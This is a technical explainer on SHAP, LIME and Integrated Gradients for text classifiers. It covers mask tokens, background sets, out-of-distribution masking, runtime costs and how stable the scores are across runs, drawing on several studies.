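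$$v(S) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} f\big(x_S,\, r^{(b)}_{\bar S}\big)$$

Here $x_S$ denotes the values kept in the record, $r^{(b)}_{\bar S}$ the values that background row *b* supplies for the removed features, and *B* the number of background rows. *SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models* (Burton and Al Moubayed, 2023) gives the default for tables as 100 rows.

For text, *B* is 1, because SHAP's masker returns a single text with mask tokens in the gaps.

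Mask tokens and background samples are easy to confuse because users set both through the same argument, `masker`. In an older version of SHAP, *_explainer.py* builds a tabular masker if the user passes a matrix and a text masker if they pass a tokeniser. It then averages the model's outputs over whatever the masker returns, though for text there is only one number to average.

The confusion also affects how people read SHAP's base value, the output from which the scores start. *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, a programmer's debugging notes in Chinese, runs DistilBERT on "What a great movie! if you have no taste." and gets a base value of −0.69 in log-odds. This is the classifier's output for a text of eleven [MASK] tokens. In the notes' log, that text has a 0.334 probability of being positive, which equals −0.69 in log-odds. The notes wrongly describe the number as the average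 sentiment of the whole dataset, though the calculation used no dataset.

### The rules of SHAP's text masker

By default, the masker replaces a removed word with the tokeniser's own mask token, which is [MASK] for BERT, or with three dots if the tokeniser has none. Users can set `mask_token` to any other string or token id. They can also set `output_type` to `token_ids` to make the masker return ids instead of a string. This avoids a second round of tokenisation, which can change the fragments next to a removed word, but the model function must then accept ids.

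The `collapse_mask_token` setting determines whether a run of removed tokens is replaced by one mask or several. Separate masks preserve the text's length and the positions of the remaining words. A single mask shortens the text and looks the same whether it replaces two words or twenty. If the classifier's output depends on text length, the scores will partly reflect this shortening.

The collapsing option defaults to `auto`. In the debugging notes' log, this setting kept one mask per token for DistilBERT. For models that generate text, SHAP's code uses three dots as the mask and turns collapsing on. It doesn't class a GPT-2 model with a classification layer as a generating model, but still uses three dots because the model's tokeniser has no mask token. Users of such classifiers should set the collapsing option themselves and record it.

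The same log contains the classifier's outputs for both halves of the sentence, converted here to log-odds. These outputs show how much a score can depend on masked text.

| Text given to the classifier | Log-odds of "positive" |
|---|---|
| eleven masks | −0.69 |
| "What a great movie!" and six masks | 8.45 |
| five masks and "if you have no taste." | −3.03 |
| the full sentence | 8.78 |

The clause "if you have no taste." raises the log-odds by 0.33 next to the praise, but lowers them by 2.34 when five masks replace the praise. PartitionExplainer averages the two effects and spreads the result, −1.00, evenly over the clause's six tokens. The clause is highlighted as negative solely because of its effect next to the masks, although it makes the actual sentence slightly more positive.

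Masking part of a text can also leave a false statement. Burton and Al Moubayed study classifiers that receive a table row written as text, such as "Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8". SHAP's rules for grouping neighbouring tokens put most of the two numbers into one group. When SHAP removes that group, the "8" from the rating follows the runtime label, so the film seems to last eight minutes.

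A custom masker keeps the table's columns separate until after the removal. It fills removed columns from 100 background rows, replaces removed words with mask tokens, and averages the classifier's outputs over the rows. For the same classifiers and inputs, its column rankings had an average Kendall's rank correlation of only 0.46 with those of the standard text masker, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The two maskers also group tokens differently, so the replacement method accounts for only part of the difference in rankings.

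### LIME deletes words or writes UNKWORDZ

LIME deletes removed words by default. If the user sets `bow` to false, it replaces each one with the string UNKWORDZ. The table shows what a classifier receives when each program removes "never very" from one sentence.

| Program | Text given to the classifier |
|---|---|
| LIME, default | The plot was dull. |
| LIME, `bow` set to false | The plot was UNKWORDZ UNKWORDZ dull. |
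| SHAP with BERT's tokeniser | The plot was [MASK] [MASK] dull. |
| SHAP with three dots, collapsed | The plot was ... dull. |

Deletion produces the only ordinary English sentence of the four, but that sentence is not neutral, because it means the opposite of the original. The versions with a placeholder look odd but at least show that something is missing.

The placeholder UNKWORDZ suits classifiers based on word counts, which ignore any word outside their vocabulary, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word. A subword tokeniser will usually split the string into several fragments instead. Some may resemble fragments of real words, such as "un", and a classifier that has learned to associate "un" with negative adjectives could react to it.

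The fragments also lengthen the text. Suppose UNKWORDZ becomes four tokens and a review has 200 words of one token each. A copy with 150 words replaced then has 650 tokens, but BERT accepts at most 512. If the software cuts off the excess, the copy loses the last words of the review, including any that LIME has recorded as present, so LIME fits its regression to incorrect data.

Setting LIME's `mask_string` option to the tokeniser's own mask token, spelled exactly as that tokeniser requires, avoids both problems. The option works only when `bow` is false. DIANNA leaves `mask_string` empty, so its users get UNKWORDZ unless they change it. Users of ferret's LIME wrapper can choose between the mask token and removal through `token_masking_strategy`. According to comments in the wrapper's code, the two choices give different results, and removal can't yet handle a copy with no tokens left.

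### Where a background set does matter for text

Three of SHAP's explainers use a background set for text classifiers. They need the text as numbers, and the contents of the set depend on the form of those numbers.

| Explainer | Contents of the background set | What each value stands against |
|---|---|---|
| KernelExplainer on word counts or TF-IDF | one row per text, one column per vocabulary word | the same word's value in the background texts, usually 0 |
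| DeepExplainer | texts as input tensors, padded or cut to one length | the embedding at the same position in the background texts |
| GradientExplainer | the same | the same, through gradients at points in between |

KernelExplainer accepts background rows as an array, a data frame or a sparse matrix, according to Tessl's summary of SHAP's interface. Replacing a word's count with a background value nearly always deletes the word, because most texts lack most words. KernelExplainer also replaces the zero counts of words that the explained text doesn't contain, so it can give "refund" a score in a text without that word if some background texts include it.

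A linear classifier makes this exact. If it adds up a weight $w_j$ times a value $x_j$ for every vocabulary word, the SHAP score of word *j* is

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar r_j)$$

where $\bar r_j$ is the average value of that word in the background. For an absent word $x_j$ is 0, so the score is $-w_j \bar r_j$. A long list of words missing from the text can share a noticeable part of the total, and a chart of the top ten words hides it. SHAP's text masker and LIME never score absent words.

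DeepExplainer requires a background in the same format as the model's input, but for text it has to explain embeddings rather than token ids. In PyTorch, the user can name a layer, and SHAP then explains that layer's input. If the user picks the layer just after the embeddings, DeepExplainer compares the embeddings of the text with those of the background texts, position by position. This is a strange comparison for language, because the seventh word of one review has no particular relation to the seventh word of another. At positions near the end of a long review, most background texts may have only padding.

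GradientExplainer makes the same comparison with gradients. It amounts to Integrated Gradients with many baselines, because it repeatedly draws a random background text and a random point on the line between that text and the input.

### How many background samples

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, measured how much SHAP's scores change from one random background set to the next. They used hospital records, not text, from 44,918 intensive care admissions in the MIMIC-III database, 3,958 of which ended in death. They trained a small neural network with two hidden layers to predict death from about 20 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and platelet count, and used DeepExplainer to explain its predictions for 13,476 admissions.

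The study tested background sets of 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 and 1,000 patients, drawing 100 random sets of each size and repeating all the explanations with each set. The table gives the variance of the scores for two measurements, summed over all explained admissions, and two statistics for how well the rankings of the measurements agreed.

| Background size | Variance, age | Variance, platelets | Same order (BLEU) | Same quarter (Jaccard) |
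|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 325.33 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 49.46 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 23.21 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Averaged over the 13,476 admissions, the variance for age corresponds to a typical deviation in predicted probability of about 0.11 with 100 background patients and 0.03 with 1,000. An error of 0.11 is large for one measurement in one prediction. Increasing the background from 100 patients to 1,000 reduced the variance by a factor of 5 to 23, depending on the measurement. This roughly matches statistical theory, which predicts a factor of 10 when averaging ten times as many independent samples.

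Yuan and colleagues ranked the measurements by the total size of their scores over all admissions, rather than for single patients, and split the ranking into quarters. The Jaccard index compares which measurements fall into each quarter, and it was already high with 100 background patients. The BLEU score, borrowed from machine translation, compares neighbouring pairs and is much stricter. Given its formula and the number of measurements, a BLEU score of 0.432 means that in more than a third of comparisons, no neighbouring pair in the quarter matched.

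Both measures were higher for the top and bottom quarters than for the middle two. With 100 patients, BLEU was 0.478 in the top quarter, 0.269 and 0.360 in the middle two, and 0.619 in the bottom one. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than the moderately important ones. Part of this pattern comes from the test itself, because a variable in a middle quarter can move up or down into another quarter, while one in the top or bottom quarter can move in only one direction.

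The statistical argument also applies to text when an explainer averages over randomly drawn background texts, so quadrupling the number of texts should roughly halve the random error. The study's specific numbers don't transfer, because embeddings and word counts vary differently from blood pressure. The study doesn't apply to SHAP's text masker or LIME, since neither draws background texts.

Yuan and colleagues advise using as large a background as possible, perhaps the whole training set. SHAP's DeepExplainer documentation recommends 100 or 1,000 random samples and advises against the whole training set because it requires too much computation. A user can check whether a background set is large enough for a given classifier by explaining the same few texts with two different random sets of that size. If the top words change, the sets are too small.

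### What to put in the background

If a background sample comes from the wrong population, enlarging it makes the scores more stable but still compares the text with the wrong baseline. Suppose a linear classifier for customer emails adds 2 to the log-odds of "complaint" if the email contains "refund". If 2% of all emails contain the word, a background of all emails gives "refund" a score of 2 × (1 − 0.02) = 1.96. With a background of complaints only, where 40% contain the word, the score is 2 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.2. For an email without the word, the score is −0.04 with the first background and −0.8 with the second.

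Both sets of scores are correct. Using all emails as the background helps explain why the classifier called this email a complaint, while using only complaints helps show how it differs from other complaints. The user should choose which emails to sample from before choosing how many to sample.

A random background sample can miss a rare class. If 1% of comments are toxic, a random background of 100 comments contains no toxic comment about 37% of the time, and two such backgrounds can give noticeably different base values. Drawing a fixed number of texts from each class removes that variation. These numbers should follow the real class proportions unless the user wants a balanced comparison, because drawing equally from each class moves the base value away from the true average.

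Yuan and colleagues also say the background should represent the full data, and they cite earlier work that picks typical examples or the centres of clusters. Background texts should match the data in language and subject matter, and also in length, at least for explainers that compare positions. If the background held only one-line reviews, those explainers would compare most of a long review with padding. The chosen texts are worth saving with the scores, because nobody can reproduce the scores without them.

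### Texts unlike anything in the training data

An ordinary classifier's training data contains no masked reviews. The usual objection to masking is that when the classifier's confidence drops, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing word or the strangeness of the text.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, share the worry but reject this argument for it. They argue that when replacing a word changes a single trained model's output, the cause is unambiguously the replacement. A model familiar with masked texts would be a different model, with different training.

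They object instead that the scores mislead people about what the scores reflect. People assume a word's score reflects what the model learned from its data, but on texts unlike the training data, the output depends heavily on things nobody means to explain, such as the model's random initialisation. In their example, a BERT classifier learned to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Every explanation compares a word with [MASK], but no training example ever corrected the classifier's output for [MASK].

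If that output were −0.7 after one training run and 0.7 after another, a word with a logit of 2 in both models would score 2.7 in the first and 1.3 in the second. Part of every score may therefore be an accident of training, although this doesn't make the scores false. A developer can get a rough idea of the risk by running the classifier on fully masked texts of several lengths, where a confident prediction is a bad sign.

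Hase and colleagues then compared five ways of removing tokens. They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, always the same ones for each method, and measured accuracy. With the missing information held constant, they treated lower accuracy as a sign of a less familiar text. The five methods were:

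- Block attention, so that no other token can take in information from the removed one.
- Replace the token with [MASK].
- Delete the token and close the gap.
- Set the token's embedding to zero.
- Let a language model such as BERT fill the gap, and average the classifier's predictions over the likely fillings.

Blocking attention to the removed words and replacing them with [MASK] worked best. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the best other method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, zero embeddings were up to 10.5 points worse than [MASK] for BERT, and deletion, LIME's default, was up to 4.7 points worse than blocking attention for RoBERTa. Hase and colleagues therefore changed LIME to block attention in their experiments. For BERT-type classifiers, this is reasonable evidence for preferring SHAP's default, [MASK], to LIME's.

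### Filling the gap with likely words

One way to meet the objection is resampling, which avoids strange texts by filling the gap with words from a language model. In "a ___ film", these might be "great", "short" and "terrible". The classifier scores each version, and the average score, weighted by each word's probability, becomes the output for the text without the word. This is close to the expected output in Lundberg and Lee's original definition. It also brings sampling back into text explanations, with the number of fillings serving as the background size.

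Resampling did badly in the comparison by Hase and colleagues, often scoring more than 10 points below the best method. This is a little puzzling, because averaging over perfect fillings should give about the best prediction possible from the remaining words. The poor accuracy may reflect poor fillings more than unfamiliar texts, since a language model has little context when 80% of a sentence is missing. Even so, the poor accuracy is a practical argument against resampling, as is the extra model call needed for every filling.

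Resampling also gives low scores to words that are predictable from their context, and better fillings would make this worse. In "two thumbs ___", a good language model will nearly always fill the blank with "up". The classifier then receives nearly the same text as before, so "up" scores near zero however much the classifier relies on it. Resampling measures what a word adds to its context, so it can miss reliance that a [MASK] score can detect.

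### Training the classifier on masked texts

Hase and colleagues prefer to make masked texts familiar to the model by training on them, a method they call Counterfactual Training. For every training text, they add a copy that has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens.

Accuracy on partly removed texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. The differences between removal methods almost disappeared, although zero embeddings were still 2.2 points behind blocked attention at 80% removal. Resampling required too much computation to include in this training.

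Keeping the original label on a nearly empty text is useful because it teaches the classifier to predict each class's share among the texts that could contain the remaining words. For a fully masked text, the best prediction is each class's share of the training data. The base value would therefore be roughly the dataset average, which is how the debugging notes incorrectly described it.

The scores changed as well. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, removing LIME's top words cut the predicted class's probability by 52 points in ordinary models and 36 points in models with the extra training. Hase and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that unfamiliar inputs strongly affect these measurements. But a model that must often predict from a few scattered words may also learn to use evidence from all over the text, so losing any one word matters less. The comparison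 can't separate these two possible effects.

The main limit of this remedy is that it explains a different model. A team still building its classifier can accept that, and 0.7 points of accuracy is a small loss. Someone who has to explain a classifier already in use can't retrain it. Training a second model on masked texts and explaining that one instead doesn't help, because the results may not hold for the model that does the task, as Hase and colleagues point out about a similar proposal. They also concede that their own training can't guarantee that random influences disappear.

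### Decoder models without a mask token

Many recent classifiers are built on GPT-style (decoder) models, which have no mask token. The mask token is the best-supported replacement for removed words in BERT, and researchers have not settled on a substitute for decoder models.

SHAP replaces a removed word with three dots. SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, which explains GPT-2's choice of the next word, sets the dots explicitly and uses one set for adjacent removed words. Three dots are useful because they occur in ordinary writing, often where a writer has left words out. But they also occur where a writer trails off or hesitates, so they are not neutral for a sentiment classifier.

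Two papers from August 2026 disagree about whether a mask can work. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces words with a [MASK] token at the embedding level, so "He is a green hand" becomes "He is a [MASK] hand". It claims that this removes the word's meaning without creating unfamiliar input. Madsen and colleagues' objection to untrained baselines applies here too, because choosing a token for each model doesn't train the model to treat that token as a missing word.

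Madsen and colleagues also run Integrated Gradients from their model's [MASK] embedding to the word's embedding. They overstate the model's advantage by describing the whole path as in-distribution, because training covered only its two ends.

Other recent work avoids using a mask. For one of its tests, *DePass* (2025) deletes tokens and joins the rest into a new prompt. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) sets the attention weights of the removed text to zero and recomputes the attention output. For a classifier, the weights must be set to zero in every layer and for every later token. Otherwise, the words after the removed word will already have absorbed information from it and will pass it on.

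*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) uses the model's attention weights to predict the effect of removing earlier tokens, which avoids most of the actual removals. The method still learns from real removals, so its scores depend on how those were done. Captum's class for text inputs marks each token as present or absent, and users should check which token id replaces the absent ones. With GPT-2, an id of 0 would replace them with exclamation marks.

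No published study seems to have repeated on decoder classifiers the five-way comparison by Hase and colleagues. Blocked attention looks like the most promising option for these models, because it did as well as [MASK] on BERT-type models and doesn't depend on a special token, but few explanation libraries offer it as a ready-made setting. A user who can't change the model's code can compare the scores from deleting words with those from replacing them with three dots, the same precaution as comparing two baselines.

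## Model calls, runtime and stability

A single explanation can take thousands of model calls, and comparing two ways of replacing words doubles that number. Making fewer calls would save time, but LIME and Kernel SHAP choose their altered texts at random, so with too few texts the top-scoring words change from one run to the next.

### The cost of one explanation

LIME makes 5,000 model calls by default, regardless of text length. Captum's Integrated Gradients makes 50 gradient calls, one per step, plus two ordinary calls if the user asks for the convergence delta.

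KernelExplainer, the SHAP library's implementation of Kernel SHAP, adjusts its sample size to the number of features *M*. SHAP's documentation gives the automatic setting as 2*M* + 2,048, which is 2,248 for 100 features. This is the number of coalitions, although the documentation describes it as the number of times the explainer re-evaluates the model. Each coalition has to run once with every background row. The code in *SHAP Computation*, a step-by-step reimplementation, shows this by copying the whole background set once for each coalition. With 100 background rows, one explanation therefore takes 224,800 model calls. For larger problems, SHAP's documentation suggests using a single reference row or a k-means summary, which replaces the rows with a few cluster centres. With a single row, the same explanation takes 2,248 calls.

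PartitionExplainer works down its tree of word groups until it has split every group or reached its call limit. In an older copy of SHAP's *_partition.py*, the default limit is 500, and `auto` also means 500. SHAP's current documentation lists `auto` as an option but doesn't give the number. Users can find this limit by explaining a long text and reading `last_eval_count`, where the older code stores the number of calls after the first two.

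Those two calls are for the fully masked text and the original. Every split then costs two more, one with each half of the group present. Each half needs splitting in two contexts, with the other half present and with it absent. If *c*(*n*) is the cost of breaking an evenly divided group of *n* units down to single units, then

$$c(n) = 2 + 4\,c(n/2), \qquad c(1) = 0$$

For 100 units, the total is about 7,340 calls. A limit of 500 is enough to finish a balanced tree of 26 units, or roughly one long sentence.

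If the explainer reaches the call limit before splitting every group, it spreads each unsplit group's score evenly over its tokens. It splits the groups with the largest effects first. This is usually a sensible use of the calls, but a clause such as "brilliantly acted and badly written" may have almost no effect as a whole because its two halves cancel out. The explainer would then leave that clause until last and might give all its words scores near zero.

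| Method and setting | Calls for 100 units | If the text gets longer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 gradient calls | no change |
| PartitionExplainer, limit of 500 | 500 | no change, but more groups stay unsplit |
| KernelExplainer, automatic, 1 background row | 2,248 | 2 more per feature |
| LIME, default | 5,000 | no change |
| PartitionExplainer, whole balanced tree | about 7,340 | about four times as many for twice the length |
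| KernelExplainer, automatic, 100 background rows | 224,800 | 200 more per feature |

### Why calls don't convert directly into seconds

A GPU can often run a batch of short texts in little more time than a single one. LIME and Kernel SHAP choose all their altered texts before running any, so they can use batches of any size. PartitionExplainer needs the result of one split before it can choose the next, so its first batch after the two opening calls contains only two texts. If PartitionExplainer reaches its evaluation limit, the batch size can also change its scores, because it chooses all the groups in a batch before it has results for any of them.

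Longer texts also take more time per call. A transformer's attention layers compare every token with every other token, so their computation grows with the square of the text's length. By default, LIME makes copies of the text with words deleted, keeping about half the words on average. These shorter copies take less time to run unless the software pads them all to the length of the longest. SHAP replaces tokens with mask tokens, which usually keeps every copy at full length.

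A gradient call adds a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass, so 50 gradient calls take about as long as 150 ordinary calls. Gradient calls also use more memory, because each layer's intermediate results must be kept until the backward pass has used them. By default, Captum runs all steps for all texts in one batch, so explaining eight texts with 50 steps puts 400 inputs into memory at once. If memory runs out, setting `internal_batch_size` splits the batch into chunks that run one after another. This takes longer but doesn't change the scores, apart from rounding.

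Integrated Gradients can't be used with a remote model, and the runtime and cost of the other methods depend on the provider. If each call takes 0.2 seconds and the service accepts one at a time, LIME's 5,000 calls take nearly 17 minutes. By contrast, a linear model over word counts on the user's own computer can process 224,800 rows quickly, because each row needs only some multiplications and a sum.

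### Measured times on text classifiers

The most useful timings come from Yang, Yin and colleagues' *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023). They used Captum's implementations to explain the predictions of two BERT classifiers on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. One classifier rated Yelp restaurant reviews, which often run to more than a hundred words. The other judged whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, a collection of mostly short sentence pairs. They explained predictions for 500 texts from each collection, using five random seeds.

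They also timed Shapley value sampling, which averages each token's contribution over a random sample of token orders. Each order needs about one call per token, so with Captum's default of 25 orders, a 200-token text takes about 5,000 calls.

In the table, rank agreement is Spearman's correlation between the token rankings of two runs, where identical rankings score 1. The shared top ten is the average number of tokens ranked in the top ten in both runs.

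| Setting | Yelp: seconds | Yelp: rank agreement | Yelp: shared top ten | MNLI: seconds | MNLI: rank agreement | MNLI: shared top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 25 samples | 1.92 | 0.04 | 1.45 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 3.41 |
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 3.47 | 0.16 | 2.47 | 2.04 | 0.24 | 4.37 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 33.40 | 0.37 | 4.38 | 20.39 | 0.52 | 6.09 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 123.29 | 0.63 | 6.93 | 89.48 | 0.76 | 7.74 |
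| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 183.72 | 0.84 | 7.02 | 128.07 | 0.75 | 7.46 |

The paper's introduction attributes the 183 seconds to Kernel SHAP, but its results give that time for Shapley value sampling.

At 2,000 samples, one model call took about 17 milliseconds on Yelp and 10 on MNLI. Yang and colleagues report that 200 samples on Yelp took more than 150 times as long as a single run of BERT, which suggests their setup gained little from batching. Better batching could probably shorten these times considerably.

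At 17 milliseconds per ordinary call, PartitionExplainer's 500 calls would take about 8 seconds and LIME's 5,000 about 84 seconds. Integrated Gradients would take about 2.5 seconds for 50 steps, and KernelExplainer would take more than an hour with 100 background rows. These are rough estimates for reviews of similar length on the same hardware.

Comparable measurements of LIME and Integrated Gradients on text classifiers are hard to find. For models of patient records, *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that explaining 137,778 cases would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. That is about 7.8 and 1.7 seconds per case, though the paper doesn't name the hardware. LIME used only 200 samples, so 5,000 samples would take roughly 1,600 hours if time grew in proportion. Integrated Gradients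 with 50 steps was 36% faster than LIME, roughly as expected if a gradient call takes as long as three ordinary calls.

Whether LIME and Kernel SHAP are feasible for such tasks depends on how many predictions need an explanation, though Fan and colleagues conclude that both are computationally infeasible. A team that audits 1,000 reviews at 33 seconds each needs a little over nine hours on one processor, which is inconvenient but feasible.

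### How much the scores change between runs

Two runs of Kernel SHAP with 200 samples on Yelp shared only two or three of their top ten tokens, although the text, model and settings were the same. Even with 2,000 samples, more than half of the top ten changed between runs. Yang and colleagues treat a rank agreement of 0.40 as the acceptable minimum. With 2,000 samples, Kernel SHAP reached that minimum on MNLI but fell just short on Yelp.

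Agreement fell as texts got longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest that single words and short phrases can have large effects, so a good estimate needs samples that contain each of them. Longer texts have more possible phrases, so a fixed number of samples covers a smaller share of them.

Two runs can produce similar scores but rank the tokens very differently. With 25 samples on Yelp, the mean squared difference between runs rounded to 0.00, the lowest in the comparison, but the rankings were almost unrelated. Probably 25 samples were too few to determine scores for a hundred or more tokens, and the regression left most scores so close to zero that they couldn't differ much between runs, whatever their order. When people read an explanation as a list of top words, agreement on those words is a better measure of stability than the difference in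 scores.

Yang and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that Shapley value sampling is the most stable estimator. On Yelp, Shapley value sampling has the best agreement over the whole ranking, but Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples is about equal on the top ten and better on the top five. On MNLI, Kernel SHAP with 8,000 samples is at least as stable on every measure of ranking and takes 30% less time.

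The SHAP library's version of Kernel SHAP may be more stable than Captum's at the same number of samples, because it doesn't draw all its coalitions at random. However, since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has by default scored only ten features, according to SHAP's documentation, so a word near the cut-off can get a clear score in one run and zero in the next. Setting `l1_reg` to `num_features(100)` keeps all 100. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) also list a faster KernelExplainer in the same version, released in March 2025, so neither scores nor timings from older versions are directly comparable.

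LIME's scores also vary between runs, though only slightly in Mardaoui and Garreau's test with 5,000 copies. Interpreto uses 100 copies by default, which for a 100-word text is only one copy per unknown score, far too few for a stable regression. *Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) lists several attempts to deal with LIME's instability, including a framework for working out how many samples a stable explanation needs and two indices that measure how much the selected features and their coefficients vary.

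### Filling whole layers before sampling

Kelodjou and colleagues trace Kernel SHAP's instability to how it chooses coalitions. They group coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains every coalition with one unit present or one unit missing, layer 2 contains every coalition with two present or two missing, and so on. The SHAP library evaluates every coalition in a layer as long as the layer's weight justifies it, then samples the rest at random from all the remaining layers.

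For 100 units, layer 1 has 200 coalitions and layer 2 has 9,900. The automatic setting of 2,248 therefore covers layer 1 and leaves 2,048 random draws. For up to 11 units, the automatic setting covers every coalition, so no randomness remains.

Their remedy, ST-SHAP, completes layers in order until too few calls remain for the next one, then samples only from that layer. With 15 features and 1,200 calls, the standard method completes two layers and draws 960 coalitions from the other five. ST-SHAP completes three layers and draws 50 coalitions from the fourth. If the user chooses a number of calls that exactly completes a layer, such as 30, 240 or 1,150 here, every run gives the same scores.

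The test used eight tabular datasets with 12 to 57 features, and ten cases from each were explained 20 times. At complete layers, all 20 runs selected the same features, and the linear formula matched the model's outputs about as well as before. That match was measured on the coalitions used to fit the formula, so it doesn't show how well the formula works on other coalitions.

Layer 1 alone needs only 2*M* calls and gives scores by a simple formula. Write *v* for the classifier's output on a coalition and *N* for the full set of units. The method first averages what unit *j* adds when it is alone and what the text loses without it:

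$$\tilde\phi_j = \frac{\big[v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset)\big] + \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\big]}{2}$$

It then adds the same amount to every unit's score so that the total is correct:

$$\phi_j = \tilde\phi_j + \frac{1}{M}\Big(v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_i \tilde\phi_i\Big)$$

On the five tables small enough for exact SHAP values, the average Kendall rank correlation with those values ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. The sizes of the scores matched less reliably. For one random forest on credit-card data, layer 1 predicted them barely better than giving every feature the same score.

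Text is harder because it has more units. Completing layers 1 and 2 for 100 units takes 10,100 calls, and adding layer 3 raises the total to 333,500. In practice, the choice is between layer 1 alone and a partly random sample.

Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, use another remedy for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. They make a fixed number of model calls, fit Kernel SHAP repeatedly to different subsets of the results, and average the scores. The repeated fits need no extra model calls. They also sample prompts in pairs, so that every document missing from one prompt is present in its partner. They report a significant gain in accuracy and an "acceptable" gain in reproducibility, but their units are a handful of documents, so the gains may differ when the units are a hundred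 words.

### Repeatable scores can be wrong

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores on every run if the model is deterministic, because the baseline and steps are fixed. The user has to switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, and even then different batch sizes may change the last few digits. PartitionExplainer is also repeatable if its tree, limit and batch size stay the same. It uses random numbers only to break ties between groups with equal effects. These ties should be rare with a neural network's raw outputs but common with a remote service that returns rounded probabilities.

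A method can give the same scores on every run and still be inaccurate. Integrated Gradients with a badly chosen baseline repeats the same misleading scores. When PartitionExplainer runs out of model calls, it splits the score evenly within each group it hasn't examined, and it repeats that split on every run.

Layer 1 shows how large such a repeatable error can be. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 if a 100-word review contains at least one of ten positive words and 0 otherwise, and the review contains all ten. Each positive word raises the output from 0 to 1 when alone and makes no difference when removed from the full review, so its average effect is 0.5. The ten averages sum to 5, but the output changes by only 1, so the method subtracts 0.04 from the score of each of the 100 words. Each positive word ends up with 0.46, although its Shapley value is 0.1. The other 90 words get −0.04 each,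 although they don't affect the output.

Fixing the random seed makes any of these methods repeatable, which is useful for reproducing a published figure. ferret, for example, runs SHAP's partition algorithm with the seed set to 42. But with LIME or Kernel SHAP, a fixed seed hides the sampling error without reducing it, since another seed might have ranked different words highest.

### Training a second model to predict the scores

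Yang and colleagues avoid sampling for new texts by training a model to predict the scores that sampling would give. They call this amortisation because one initial calculation serves many later explanations. They first score a collection of texts by Shapley value sampling with 25 orders, then train a second BERT model, with a linear layer that turns each token's vector into one number, to reproduce those scores.

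An explanation then takes less than 50 milliseconds. The advertised speed-up of up to 60 times is relative to Kernel SHAP with 200 samples; with 2,000 samples, it is 400 to 600 times. The next table shows how well each method's ranking matched the reference scores. The last row compares two runs of the reference method, which gives a rough upper limit for the other methods.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
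|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Amortised model | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 0.75 |

On Yelp, the amortised model takes only 50 milliseconds and performs somewhere between sampling estimates that use 2,000 and 8,000 samples. On MNLI, it is only a little better than an estimate that uses 200. This difference is not surprising, because sentiment depends heavily on words that mean much the same in every review, whereas an MNLI label depends on how two particular sentences relate.

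The training data is slow to compute. Yang and colleagues computed reference scores for 25,000 Yelp reviews, which at 184 seconds each would take an A100 more than 50 days. They report good results from about 5,000 reviews, which would take between ten and eleven days. Even with 5,000 reviews, the method saves time over Kernel SHAP at 2,000 samples only after about 27,500 explanations, not counting the time to train the second model. Any change to the classifier requires new reference scores.

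The trained model always gives the same scores for the same text, but those scores still depend on the random seed used in training. Agreement between two models trained on the same data with different seeds was only 0.76 on Yelp and 0.77 on MNLI. With a tenth of the data, it fell to 0.40 and 0.45.

More fundamentally, the second model never runs the classifier on altered versions of the new text. It predicts scores from patterns in earlier explanations, so it can miss the classifier's unusual reaction to a rare name or a typing error, which may be what a developer is looking for. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare tokens, and they correct its predictions with a few rounds of Shapley value sampling. Two rounds raise the Yelp figure from 0.61 to 0.64. Five rounds raise it to 0.71, but five rounds without the second model already give 0.69.

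Amortisation, which trains a separate model to predict attributions, makes sense for a service that explains every prediction of a classifier that rarely changes. For a few hundred suspicious predictions, it makes more sense to use the model calls to explain those texts directly.

### Setting the number of calls

Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to a software package that includes the method, encourages users to try different numbers of samples to balance accuracy and runtime. Doubling the number until the top words settle is a simple way to do this:

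1. Choose about ten texts, including some of the longest, and decide how many top words matter for the task. Five is often enough.
2. For LIME or KernelExplainer, start with 500 samples and double the number each time, using a new random seed. Stop when the top five words and their signs stay the same through two doublings in a row.
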